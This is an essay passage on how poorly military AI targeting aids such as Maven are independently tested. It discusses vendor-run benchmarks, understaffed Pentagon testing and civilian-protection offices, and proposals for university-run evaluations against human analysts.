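Most published tests, including the DASH experiments, cover only the first rows of the scorecard. The most recent public accuracy figures for Maven, from 2024, have the same limit. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in tests by the XVIII Airborne Corps, Maven correctly identified 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven has probably improved since. The tests also compared the software alone with people alone, so they do not show how well an analyst performs with Maven, which is how the Army uses it.

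The companies that sell the software do much of the testing. Kane and Chaudhry call this a "rent-a-bench" model, in which the Pentagon relies on vendors' benchmarks and does not own the methods needed to check them. Defence accounts for about 2 percent of all AI evaluation efforts, mostly in narrow areas such as cybersecurity, according to CSIS research cited in an essay by codeproject, a Substack newsletter.

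Two Pentagon offices could do independent tests, but both are short of staff. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In its January 2025 annual report, the office reported that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against technologies such as AI (Bertuca 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*). Four months later, Secretary Hegseth halved its staff. Kane and Chaudhry write that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models.

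DOT&E wants better simulations because safety, secrecy and cost limit what it can test live. Its list of gaps includes long-range weapons, missile defence, cyber and electronic warfare, drones and space, but not decision aids.

The other office, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Office, began building clearer test procedures in the spring of 2026, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to in-person work. Congress has authorised a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI models and a committee to oversee AI. By August 2026, all three were past their deadlines and none existed.

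Evaluators lack data too. Vendor contracts often don't give the Pentagon the right to train AI on data from its own operations. Kane and Chaudhry also write that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications during the Iran war were correct. Without that number, evaluators cannot fill in even the early rows of a scorecard for the war.

Checks after a strike have weakened as well. Shoker and Dorsey cite a Pentagon report that the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence fell from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Air Force Times reports that Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties shrank from ten people to one. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) adds that the Pentagon scrapped a records database. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report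 Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) found that the military had not accounted for dozens of people harmed in 2025.

The Pentagon says that an AI assistant and a new layer of civilian data in Maven cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97 percent in an Army exercise. This figure measures speed, although the tool's purpose is to prevent harm. Shoker and Dorsey object that saving time does not necessarily mean protecting civilians better.

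Canadian and British staff took part in the DASH experiments alongside the Americans. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* recommends that armed forces keep testing their workflows as well as their models, and warns against letting operational efficiency replace strategy.

Pentagon policy also leaves little time for a proper trial. The January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable ones available, within 30 days of their release. The 334-game trial would take 84 working days, so a new model could be in use for months before the trial ended. Finishing within 30 days would require running about 16 games at a time instead of four. It would be more practical to run the full trial once on the whole system of staff and software. A smaller set of the same games could then be repeated whenever the model changes, although it would catch only a large decline.

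Involving testers earlier would also help. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, made 13 recommendations for weapons testing, including involving testers in purchase planning, testing in repeated rounds and asking users for their views throughout. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

Kane and Chaudhry propose that Congress pay universities and federally funded research centres to test military AI on classified data. They would compare its accuracy with that of human analysts and measure how carefully operators check its output at wartime speed, repeating the tests for each new version. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also test whether an aid still follows its operators' intent when time is short and a crisis is escalating. Neither proposal would test whether the side with the aid gets closer to its end state. The same universities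 and research centres could test this too if a government gave them a written end state and paid for people to play the adversary.
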